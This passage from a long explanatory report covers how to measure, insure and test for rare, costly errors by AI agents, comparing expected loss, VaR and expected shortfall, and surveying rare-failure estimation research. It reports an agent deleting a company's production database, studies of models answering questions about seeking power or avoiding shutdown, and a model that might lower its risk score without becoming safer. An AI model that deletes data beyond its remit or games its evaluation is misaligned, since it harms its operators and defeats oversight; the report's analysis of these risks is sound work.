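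With the shared fault, the chance of failure drops to 0.25% a year. The owners are better off, since they can lose only what they put in. Everyone else is much worse off, because the losses the company leaves unpaid average about $99,000 a year, compared with about $1,400 when errors are independent. This gives an owner who cares only about survival a reason to use VaR, and a customer or regulator a reason to object.

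If failures are independent, defenders of expected loss can reasonably argue that C's savings would protect the company from rare large losses. C saves $300,000 a year compared with A, and if the company puts that money in the reserve, it becomes very hard to bankrupt after a few ordinary years. This argument fails for the shared fault, because no realistic amount of saving covers $40 million.

### Samuelson's lunch bet

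Economists have argued about this kind of reasoning since 1963, when Paul Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* described a bet he had offered some colleagues at lunch. They would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain. But he offered to take 100 such bets, because the law of averages would make him almost sure to come out ahead.

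Samuelson called this a fallacy. A hundred tosses make a loss very unlikely, but they also raise the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000, and someone who maximises expected utility has to weigh both. He proved that a person who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach must also refuse any sequence of them. After 99 tosses, the hundredth is a single bet, which the person would refuse, so an offer of 100 is no better than an offer of 99. The same reasoning applies at each step down to one.

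The argument depends heavily on the condition that the single toss is refused at every level of wealth. Under Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, in which equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally, anyone with more than $200 should accept the toss, so refusing it at every level takes extreme caution. Samuelson warned that a long sequence may be sensible if winnings along the way would make single bets acceptable. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) reports that some behavioural researchers think turning down a long series of good bets merely shows misplaced faith in expected utility.

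A large number of agent runs isn't by itself a reason to ignore the tail. A company with $100 million in assets can treat C's errors as an ordinary expense from the first run, because a $100,000 loss is small to it. A company that would close after a $100,000 loss is at risk from the first run, and a million more runs don't remove that risk, although the savings might. Going from 100,000 runs of C to a million cuts the standard deviation of the total loss from half the mean to a sixth of it, but raises it in dollars from about $100,000 to $316,000.

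Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles its maximum loss. If it also doubles the number of owners, the risk is divided among more people, so each owner's maximum loss stays the same and a loss becomes less likely.

### The provider's average and the user's data

That distinction matters for a provider with a million users. Suppose each user runs C 100 times a year and the errors are independent. The provider can then expect 1,000 large errors a year, with a standard deviation of about 32, and a total loss of $200 million. The standard deviation of the total loss is only $3 million, or 1.5%, so the large losses average out almost entirely for the provider.

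But a thousand of those users have each lost $100,000 or the only copy of their data. If the provider compensates them, it spreads the risk across all its customers and can fairly choose agents by expected loss. If its terms leave the loss with the user, the average on its dashboard doesn't match what any user actually loses.

A user who has to bear the loss is choosing between two yearly costs. A costs $500 in small errors. C costs $100 in small errors and has a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100,000 loss, which is worth another $100 on average. If an insurer will cover the large loss for less than $400, the user should take C and buy the policy, however much they fear the loss. (Money has to be an adequate replacement for what they lost, which for family photographs it isn't.)

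### What insurers would charge for the tail

Whether the premium could be that low depends on how much capital the insurer must hold. Trout and colleagues explain that, for the same expected loss, more variable losses require more capital. Regulators typically require enough to cover a one-in-200-year loss. For the company with 100,000 independent runs, the insurer would have to hold about $18,000 above the mean loss for A and $304,000 above it for C.

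If investors want 10% a year on that capital, C's buffer costs $30,400 a year, or 30 cents per run. C then costs about $2.30 per run, compared with just over $5 for A. So when errors are independent, rare large losses deserve some extra weight, but far less than would make A the better choice.

Holding $40 million against the shared fault would cost $4 million a year, or $40 per run, and A would be much cheaper. An insurer could lower this cost by covering 100 such companies with unrelated faults. It would have a 22% chance of at least one $40 million claim in a year, and would need to prepare for two to meet the one-in-200-year standard. It would hold roughly $700,000 of capital per company, at a cost of 70 cents per run. But if all 100 companies use the same model and share its fault, the claims arrive together and total $4 billion, and full cover again costs $40 per run.

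Worse, the one-in-200-year standard would not require any capital for that event, which happens only once in 400 years, because the standard is a VaR and ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold. Trout and colleagues want insurers to model catastrophe scenarios, including estimates of the largest probable loss. Such an estimate could account for the fault if someone thinks of the scenario.

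They also warn that if the tail gets heavy enough, pooling stops working for insurers, because each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. They see signs that the tail is getting heavier. The best-known case of 2022 was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. For now they judge the risk of many simultaneous claims to be low, or manageable with exclusions. Several of them work in insurance, and the lead author's firm specialises in AI cover. This gives them an interest in agents being insurable, but also reason to know what insurers will refuse to cover.

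The losses that insurers currently refuse to cover come largely from shared faults. Trout and colleagues report that insurers keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars and exclude losses from events such as large outages at a model provider. Trout and colleagues also recommend excluding failures of upstream models more generally. Under such a policy, a company using C could recover the cost of an occasional $100,000 error, which a large company could absorb anyway, but it would have to pay for the $40 million day itself.

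## Whether the tail can be measured before deployment

The insurance calculations assumed that Agent C's one-in-100,000 chance of a large error was known. A real company has to estimate that chance from tests, which seldom include the runs that matter most. In 1,000 runs, Agent B has about a 10% chance of making at least one $100,000 error, and Agent C has about a 1% chance. A critic can fairly object that tail measures describe errors the tester hasn't seen.

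With 1,000 runs, the estimated 99% ES is the average of only the ten largest losses. If Agent B makes ten errors, its estimated ES is $100 when none is large and $10,090 when one is. Its true ES is $1,099, and no test of this size can produce an estimate close to that. Agent A's estimate is almost always $100, which is correct. In about 43% of such tests, B makes fewer than ten errors, all of them small, and so appears to have a lower ES than A.

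Switching to expected loss doesn't help. To estimate it to within roughly 20%, a tester needs about 830,000 runs of B and 2.5 million runs of C, the same number it took for C's total loss to stabilize. The objection therefore applies to every measure that includes the losses from rare large errors. The mean error rate avoids it only because it leaves those losses out.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a large error with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a clean test leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

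(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n runs without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

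A tester needs 30,000 runs without a large error to rule out B's rate of one in 10,000. Ruling out C's rate takes 300,000 such runs, and ruling out aviation's ceiling of one in a billion would take three billion. If one large error occurs in n runs, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out C's rate takes 474,000 runs instead of 300,000.

An evaluation that finds no failures can still leave open a low but nonzero failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. The true rate could still be as high as one in 930.

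A clean test of this length is also hard to pass. An agent whose rate is exactly one in 100,000 gets through 300,000 runs without a large error only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent needs a rate about 28 times lower than the limit. A company that insists on a clean test will reject many agents that meet its requirement.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a clean test would happen at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound. It doesn't mean that the rate is below the bound with 95% probability. To calculate that probability, the tester also needs a view of how likely the different rates were before the test.

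Independence between runs matters as much here as it did for error rates. A test of 300,000 runs might consist of 300 tasks attempted 1,000 times each. If large errors happen only on certain tasks, the tester has sampled only 300 tasks, and finding no large errors shows only that fewer than about 1% of tasks are dangerous.

Multiplying the upper bound on the rate of large errors by the cost of one can mislead as a cautious estimate of expected loss, because the bound depends on the number of tests. Suppose one vendor tests its agent 1,000 times and another tests its agent 10,000 times, and neither sees a $100,000 error. The estimates are $300 and $30 per run, and the tenfold difference comes only from the number of tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen to be conservative may backfire when used in later decisions. It recommends using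 all the available information and keeping the whole range of uncertainty in the calculation.

### A million years of testing

Software engineers ran into the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

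They also checked whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because frequent bugs show up early and leave the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

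Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record is worth to somebody who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a period t₀ without failure, the probability of a further period t without failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure has, on that record alone, only an even chance of lasting as long again. If a company has tested an agent 300,000 times without a large error and plans 100,000 runs a year, the chance of no large error is 75% over the first year and 50% over the first three. Justifying much better odds would take strong evidence from outside the test.

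Agents are easier to test than aircraft in that tests can run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in testing. If an input arrives once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, their million years of testing shrink to 16 days. A developer running 10,000 copies of an agent in sandboxes, at ten minutes per run, could finish 300,000 runs in five hours. At $1 per run, that would cost $300,000, which a large developer can afford. The three billion runs needed to support a claim of one failure in a billion runs would cost $3 billion.

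When testers can easily run an agent many times, the doubts are more about the test itself. Looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that fast simulation had eased the sample-size problem, so it now mattered more whether the test environment and the program that judges the results could be trusted. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be perfectly safe or as dangerous as B, and there is a 5% chance that the sandbox lacks whatever triggers the large errors, such as the stray token at PocketOS. The probability that the agent is dangerous then never falls below 4.8%, however many clean runs the tester adds.

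They also denied setting a numerical limit on what anyone can validate, although other writers credit them with limits of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

Prior evidence can shorten a test considerably. Zhao and colleagues ask an assessor for a single statement of belief and assume the least favourable distribution of failure rates that agrees with it. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that an agent makes a large error in at most one run in a million. The least favourable distribution then has a 90% chance that the agent's rate is exactly one in a million and a 10% chance that it is just over one in 100,000. The assessor needs about 83,000 clean runs to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. With only 50% prior confidence, the assessor needs about 327,000, so the prior belief does not shorten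 the test.

It is hard to see where 90% confidence in a language model would come from. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues expect such confidence to come mainly from simple safety systems that engineers can verify in the usual way, such as one that stops the car. The equivalent for an agent would be a spending limit or a gate on deletions. Zhao and colleagues also warn against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers must take over, since the trend may not continue.

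### A line through the ten worst scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also extrapolate in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, but over the number of queries a fixed model receives rather than over successive versions. A test usually records only whether a model failed on a query. They instead estimate the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour, either from the model's word probabilities or by repeating the query many times. This estimate can distinguish a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts from a perfectly safe one, even though both would almost always pass a single test.

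The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst in 100,000.

On this line, the logarithm of p shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. If the worst query in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. It would shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase, so the worst query in 10,000 would fail with probability 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 would fail about 1.7% of the time.

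Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes, the figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low about a third of the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere.

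A margin of a factor of ten is too wide for choosing reliably between agents B and C, because they differ by exactly that much. The method also requires test queries to come from the same distribution as real ones, which would not be true if an attacker adapted to the model. The researchers also didn't test models taking actions, and choosing "seek power" in a multiple-choice question may have little to do with what an agent does when it has access to an account.

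### Where the line fails

The forecast depends on the tail staying straight beyond the test data and on the test containing the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast is too low if the scores climb faster than the line and too high if they flatten out. It also shows that the forecast may be far too low if deployment brings a rare kind of input that the test lacks, because the line describes only the ordinary inputs. Random noise usually makes a line through ten points overpredict, but not by enough to rely on it to offset an underprediction.

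A test of the forecast used real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For one set of prompts, picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

A better forecasting formula can't recover information that the common inputs don't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the worst deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. This training could make a model predictable by making it uniformly bad. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose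 from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore keeps only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score.

In the password game, where users try to extract a secret from the model, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to leak less cut it by a factor of less than six. Both methods reduced the worst-case risk by about the same amount.

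Their other main experiment is one of the few in this literature with an agent that takes actions. The agent walks across a grid towards a goal, and about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. A test of 96 layouts usually includes none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 has about three. Their method reduced the forecast error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training for higher scores, which reduced it by a factor of 15. After a further statistical correction to both, the factors were 52 for their method and 26 for ordinary training. The score was regret, meaning how much worse the agent did than the best possible route, so a severe failure counted for more than a mild one.

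A grid is very different from a company's cloud account, though, and the method needs many examples of the rare tasks for training. A developer who had never thought of stray tokens wouldn't have included examples of them. Schwarzer and Niekum also caution that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. They looked for this in 8,064 longer answers per model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

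### Making failures common on purpose

Failures can also be rare because the model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a harmless output thousands of times and then a harmful one. In importance sampling, the tester samples from an altered copy of the model that fails often, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the alteration.

Suppose a model deletes the wrong file in one run out of 100,000, and the altered copy does so in one out of ten. If each of those deletions is 10,000 times as likely in the copy, it counts as 1/10,000 of a deletion. In 1,000 runs, the copy makes about 100 such deletions, which count as 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives the original rate of one in 100,000. A thousand runs of the original model would most likely have included no such deletions.

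In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the altered copy by activation steering, which shifts the model's internal calculations by a fixed amount towards unsafe answers. They tune the size of the shift to keep the copy close enough to the original for the weights to remain stable. On 313 harmful requests and five open models, estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

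The ordinary samples already show how misleading one answer per request can be. On the usual test, which takes only a model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. In 10,000 attempts per request, Llama produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

The copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose half of the original's wrong deletions go through an old API that the copy almost never uses. A test of ordinary size would then typically produce an estimate of half the true rate, and the tester couldn't tell from the data that it was too low. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a customer of a commercial model doesn't have.

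Two papers from the autumn of 2026 extend the idea to rarer failures. In one of them, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain the model's weights to make the failure more likely, guided by a smooth signal, so they don't need any examples of the failure to start. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in their most verifiable tests, even with the retraining included. They raise the concern of agents deleting production databases in their introduction, but they tested the method on text events, such as whether particular words appear, in two small models. On the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for the rarest events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

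Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after a round of safety training to see which way the training moved the word probabilities. They push the model in the opposite direction, past its starting point, until failures are common. They then measure the failure rate and how fast it is changing, and use both to extrapolate back to the real model. In their running example, a model completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens, and it fails if it uses a plain comparison whose timing could leak information. Two thousand attempts typically contain no failures, which is too few to estimate the rate directly. Of 41 estimates made with the method, 37 came within a factor of three of direct measurements, for rates down to about one in 100,000. That would be accurate enough to tell B from C, if the method worked as well on agents.

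### From outside the model

Customers and independent testers usually see only a model's inputs and outputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only these to estimate the probability of severe responses. They generate random prompts from a fixed recipe, keep the ones with the worst responses, and vary those to find more prompts whose responses are at least as bad. Then they raise the severity threshold and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts survive each of four steps, responses at least as bad as the final threshold have a probability of one in 10,000. Each step involves only a common event, so the tester doesn't have to keep sampling random prompts until one produces a rare response.

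Eshra and colleagues tried this on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. They measured severity by the length of a response or, for the open models, by how much it repeated itself, since long or repetitive responses waste computing power. This gave them a probability for each level of severity, much like Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. But the prompts come from an artificial procedure, and they say the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

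The steps also require a measure that varies by degrees. Response length works because a response can be slightly or far too long. Database deletion is harder to use because the database is intact until the agent deletes it, and a tester can't easily rank two harmless runs by how close they came. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which borrows its methods from physics, likewise uses quantities that vary by degrees, namely how hard a small story-writing model's text is to read and how probable the text is.

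| Work | What it needs | Tested on | Measures cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Test queries like the real ones, and a straight tail | Single answers and multiple-choice questions | No |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Training tasks that include the rare kinds | First words of answers, and an agent on a grid | Only on the grid |
| Angell and colleagues | Access to the model's internals | Single answers | No |
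| Yang and colleagues | Access to the weights, and a signal to train on | Text from two small models | No |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | The model before and after safety training | Code completions | No |
| Eshra and colleagues | A severity score that rises gradually | Single answers | As length or repetition |

None of these experiments involved an agent using real tools over many steps. The estimates may be worse for such agents, because small mismatches between a model and its altered copy compound with every word, and an agent's run can be thousands of words long.

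### What a finite test can guarantee

A tester who distrusts extrapolation can work out what the data guarantee without assuming anything about the tail's shape. The runs must still be independent and come from the same distribution as deployment.

The largest loss in 299 runs is an upper bound on the 99% VaR, with 95% confidence. Each run has at least a 1% chance of a loss at or above the 99% VaR, so the chance that all 299 fall below it is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. With 1,000 runs, the fifth-largest loss is an upper bound with at least the same confidence. To bound the 99.999% VaR this way, the tester needs about 300,000 runs, the same number as the rule of three gives.

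ES is harder to bound because it depends on how large the unseen losses could be, so the tester must assume a maximum. Suppose Agent A completes n runs and never loses more than $100, but its permissions would allow it to lose $100,000. By the rule of three, up to 3/n of its runs could have larger losses, and in the worst case, all of those would lose the maximum. After 1,000 runs, the 1% tail would then consist of 0.3% of all runs at $100,000 and 0.7% at $100, for an average loss of $30,070.

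| Runs with no loss above $100 | Bound on 99% ES, losses up to $100,000 | Bound on 99% ES, losses capped at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $30,070 | $1,570 |
| 10,000 | $3,097 | $247 |
| 300,000 | $200 | $105 |

A's true expected shortfall (ES) is $100, but after 1,000 runs testers could not guarantee that it was below B's $1,099. After 300,000 runs, they could guarantee that it was no more than $200, which is C's ES. At first, capping losses helps far more than extra testing. With the cap, 10,000 runs support a tighter bound than 100,000 runs would without it, because the cap limits how large the unseen losses can be.

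Quantile Risk Control, a general method of this kind, bounds the whole loss distribution at once, so the tester can derive bounds for VaR, ES and other weighted averages and may choose among them after seeing the data. Conformal tail risk control applies related statistics to language models, using a modest number of human ratings to set a cut-off on an automatic score so that the ES of the harm people would perceive stays below a chosen limit. Both methods give reliable results when the tail holds a fair number of observations, but 1,000 runs are too few for either to provide much information about a one-in-100,000 failure. Even with about 45 prompts in each tail, the comparison of chat models by Abhishek and colleagues produced intervals too wide to separate some neighbouring models.

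### Checking a forecast of expected shortfall

Suppose two vendors forecast different losses for the same agent, and after deployment the company wants to know whose forecast was closer. If they forecast the average loss, the company can add up each vendor's squared errors, because a forecast of the true average gives the lowest total in the long run. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if there is a scoring rule whose expected value is lowest at the true answer. VaR is elicitable. At the 99% level, its scoring rule adds 1 point for every dollar by which the forecast exceeds the loss and 99 points for every dollar by which it falls short.

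ES alone is not elicitable, as a small example proves. Agent A has a 99% ES of $100, and so does an agent that loses $1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and nothing otherwise. If a scoring rule for ES existed, a forecast of $100 would have the lowest expected score for each agent. If a company gave half its runs to each, the expected score for the combined runs would be the average of the two, so $100 would still have to be the best forecast. But 0.05% of the combined runs lose $1,000 and the rest of the worst 1% lose $100, so the true ES is $145.

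This result is the basis for Embrechts's complaint that nobody can backtest ES (check it against later losses). Supporters of ES reply that comparing two forecasts is different from checking one, and that a bank can check an ES figure by testing whether its losses beyond the VaR are as large as the model predicted.

There is also a way to score ES, as long as each forecaster names a VaR too. The reserve formula for ES provides it. For a forecast VaR of v and a forecast ES of e, and with e above zero, the score for a run with loss L is

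ln e + [ v + max(L − v, 0) ÷ (1 − level) ] ÷ e

The average of the part in square brackets is smallest when v is the true VaR, and that minimum equals the true ES. With v fixed at the true VaR, the whole expression is smallest when e is the true ES. VaR and ES are therefore jointly elicitable. For Agent C at the 99% level, with v at $100, an ES forecast of $200 has an expected score of 6.30, compared with 6.60 for $100 and 6.49 for $400.

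But elicitability doesn't supply the missing data. In 99 out of 100 batches of 1,000 runs, C makes no large error, and the wrong forecast of $100 scores better than the right one of $200. VaR at 99% is easier to check because it concerns events that happen once in 100 runs. VaR at 99.999% would take as long to check as any other measure that depends on C's large errors.

### How often, and how much

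The loss from large errors depends on how much each one costs as well as how often they occur. A tester who knew C's exact rate of large errors would still need to know whether such an error costs more or less than about $400,000 to say whether C was cheaper than A.

Most of the new methods estimate only how often failures happen, not how severe they are, as the table of their requirements shows. Angell and colleagues use a judge that grades harm in five steps, but they then count every answer at 0.75 or above as harmful and the rest as safe. The two exceptions measure severity as regret on a grid and as the length or repetitiveness of a response, neither of which resembles a company's losses.

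Importance sampling could also estimate expected loss if the tester multiplied each weighted failure by its loss in dollars instead of counting it as one. In the example of the altered copy, 100 wrong deletions at $100,000 each, weighted by 1/10,000 and divided by 1,000 runs, give an expected loss of $1 per run. Someone would have to put a dollar figure on every simulated deletion, and a single enormous loss could dominate the result, but the tester would have 100 failures to work from instead of none.

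Experiments can also measure the damage from a failure without using an agent. Before Cursor deleted PocketOS's database, an engineer could have deleted a copy of it, tried to restore it from the backups, and timed the recovery.

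## Choosing a measure for a deployment

A company that has tested its agents and timed its recovery from a deleted database still has to choose a measure for ranking the agents. The choice depends mostly on five facts about the deployment: whether errors cost about the same, whether anyone can put a price on them, how many independent runs are covered by whoever pays for the losses, whether a single loss could ruin that payer, and whether testers can estimate the tail. The payer may be the company, its customers or an insurer.

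### From answers to a measure

| Answers | Measure | Who would still object |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost about the same | Mean error rate | Someone who suspects that the severe errors are only too rare to have appeared |
| Costs differ but have prices, one bearer pools many independent runs, and no loss threatens it | Expected loss | A customer whose own loss the pool doesn't repay |
| Costs have prices, but runs are few or share faults, and testers can estimate the tail | Expected loss, with a ceiling on expected shortfall (ES) | A risk-neutral owner, who sees the ceiling as money spent for nothing |
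| People can rank the losses but not price them | A ceiling on the probability of each grade, or VaR at several levels | Someone who thinks every ceiling implies a price |
| One loss could ruin the bearer, and nobody can estimate its probability | A cap on any single loss, then the same questions again | Someone who thinks the cap prevents more good work than harm |

The case in the first row requires the least evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, adds that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the possible harm is minor. It leaves the organisation to set the acceptable rate, since the organisation knows the consequences of errors.

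To judge whether pooling will average out its losses, the bearer can count the large errors it expects in a year. If it expects 100 independent errors, the actual number will usually be within about 20% of that. If it expects only one, as with 100,000 runs of C, the losses won't average out within the year. When one fault can make many runs fail, the company should count faults instead of runs, and the total is often below one a year however many runs the agent does.

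In practice, the last row of the table is the first one to check. If a loss could close the company and nobody knows how likely it is, ranking agents by an estimate of that likelihood is pointless. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that tail risk is hard to control because the events that define it are the least observed. The paper's method adjusts a system as losses occur. That can work for toxic text, where one bad answer is survivable, but it is little use if the first large loss closes the company.

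### Do rare actions dominate?

A simple test is to calculate what share of an agent's expected loss comes from its worst 0.1% of runs. In 100,000 runs, that means adding up the 100 largest losses and dividing by the total loss across all runs.

| | Loss in the worst 100 runs | Total loss | Share | Share if every error cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $10,000 | $500,000 | 2% | 2% |
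| Agent B | $1,009,000 | $1,099,000 | 92% | 10% |
| Agent C | $109,900 | $199,900 | 55% | 10% |

The last column is included because a low error rate alone raises the share. An agent that errs in one run out of 2,000 has all its errors in the worst 0.1%, so its share is 100% even if every error costs $5. The important comparison is how far the share exceeds the figure for equal errors. There is no natural cut-off, but if the share is above half and well above that figure, most of the company's losses come from runs that an ordinary test will probably miss.

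Like every tail estimate, the test is weak because it depends on very few runs. In 1,000 runs, the worst 0.1% is a single run. If C makes ten small errors and no large one in those runs, its measured share is 10% instead of 55%.

It therefore also helps to calculate how many runs a company needs before it can dismiss the tail. Dividing the expected loss per run from ordinary errors by the cost of the worst error the agent's permissions allow gives the rate at which that one error would cost as much as all the others combined. If Agent A, whose ordinary errors cost $5 per run, had access to something worth $100,000, that rate would be one in 20,000. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take 60,000 runs without that error. With fewer runs, a company can't claim that A's tail is unimportant, however many small errors it has recorded.

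### The period, then the level

Suppose Agent A gains a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $100,000 on each run, while its small errors stay the same. Its 95% ES per run rises from $100 to only $120, because ES averages the one large loss with 4,999 small ones. Normal variation between tests could hide a change that size. Its 99.9% ES rises from $100 to $1,099. VaR would not reveal the new danger at any level up to 99.999%.

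Choosing the period first avoids much of this trouble. The natural period is the time the bearer needs to refill its reserve, often a year. The level then follows from how often the bearer is willing to have losses exceed the reserve. If once in a century is acceptable, the level is 99% for the yearly total loss.

The right per-run VaR level depends on the number of runs a year. If a single loss may exceed the limit once in a century, a deployment with 100,000 independent runs a year may exceed it in one run out of ten million, which is a per-run VaR level of 99.99999%. At 1,000 runs a year, the level is 99.999%.

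Yearly VaR can also leave out a rare large error if the agent runs infrequently. With 1,000 runs a year, C's chance of a large error is just under 1%, so the yearly 99% VaR just excludes it, while the yearly 99% ES is about $100,000. Whoever bears the losses from an agent with few runs should therefore use ES, or VaR at a higher level.

A company still has to decide how much risk to accept. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* doesn't solve the problem of choosing a risk level, but suggests inferring it from people's behaviour or stated preferences. Companies already have some data of this kind. For example, a company that insures losses above $250,000 has shown roughly where it stops treating a loss as routine.

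### Combining an average, a ceiling and a cap

The measures can do different jobs in one rule:

minimise expected loss, subject to ES of the yearly total ≤ B and any single loss ≤ M

Here B is the reserve the bearer can afford, and M is the most it will risk on one run. The table applies the rule to 100,000 independent runs a year.

| | Expected yearly loss | 99% ES of the yearly loss | Largest single loss |
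|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $500,000 | $518,000 | $100 |
| Agent B | $1,099,000 | $2.0 million | $100,000 |
| Agent C | $200,000 | $545,000 | $100,000 |
| Agent C with a $5,000 cap | $105,000 | $124,000 | $5,000 |

With B at $600,000 and M at $100,000, both A and C are acceptable, and the company should choose C because it costs $300,000 less a year on average. With B at $530,000, only A is acceptable. The company would then pay an average of $300,000 more a year to lower its ES by $27,000, so it should question the ceiling. Capping C's losses is better than either option, provided the cap blocks little legitimate work.

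The cap is for errors whose probability nobody knows. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for authorising AI systems that similarly limits the size, rate, scope and duration of any single failure. The method still classes a severe consequence as severe when a safeguard is in place, because the safeguard may fail. It reports expected, stressed and tail losses separately, without combining them into an overall score. Nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

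Another option is to combine risks, costs and benefits in a single sum. Xu and colleagues add the expected claim, a weighted ES, the cost of controls and the cost of administration, then subtract the value of the work to the buyer. They consider a deployment viable if the result is zero or less. Under this rule, valuable enough work can justify any tail risk, which a ceiling would prevent. Whether to prefer the sum or the ceiling depends on whether one thinks a company is entitled to take any risk if the work is valuable enough.

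### Harms with prices and harms with limits

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a November paper from the American University of Beirut, try to give each side its own territory. They divide failures into those whose damage has a defensible price, such as wasted staff time, and those that people can only rank by severity, such as a dangerous clinical error. The first kind enters an expected cost per request:

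cost = computing + retries + human review + sum of (probability × damage) over the priced failures

The sum excludes failures of the second kind, each of which has a maximum allowed probability instead. Delay, computing resources and exposure of private data also have limits. Among the systems that meet every limit, the best has the highest net value, which is the value of correctly completed work minus the cost.

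They subtract the cost instead of dividing by it because a ratio favors systems that do little but do it cheaply. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1. One system answers 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request, and another answers 90% correctly at $0.10. Value divided by cost is 20 for the first and 9 for the second. But after costs, the first earns $0.19 per request and the second $0.80, so almost any company would want the second.

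The damage in the formula is meant to include harm to users and third parties as well as the operator's own costs. If it covered only those costs, a system could look efficient because the people it harms have no claim to compensation. Abbas and colleagues also want the probability limits to hold for each affected group, which would catch the billing agent whose errors all fall on Spanish-speaking customers. They don't want the operator to set the prices and limits alone, since lower prices and looser limits make more deployments look acceptable.

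The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. Its main gap is that it counts priced failures only by their expected cost. A $40 million failure with a clear price and a tiny probability adds almost nothing to the expected cost, even if it would bankrupt the company. Abbas and colleagues allow a company to set a probability limit on priced failures too, but the formula doesn't indicate when one is needed.

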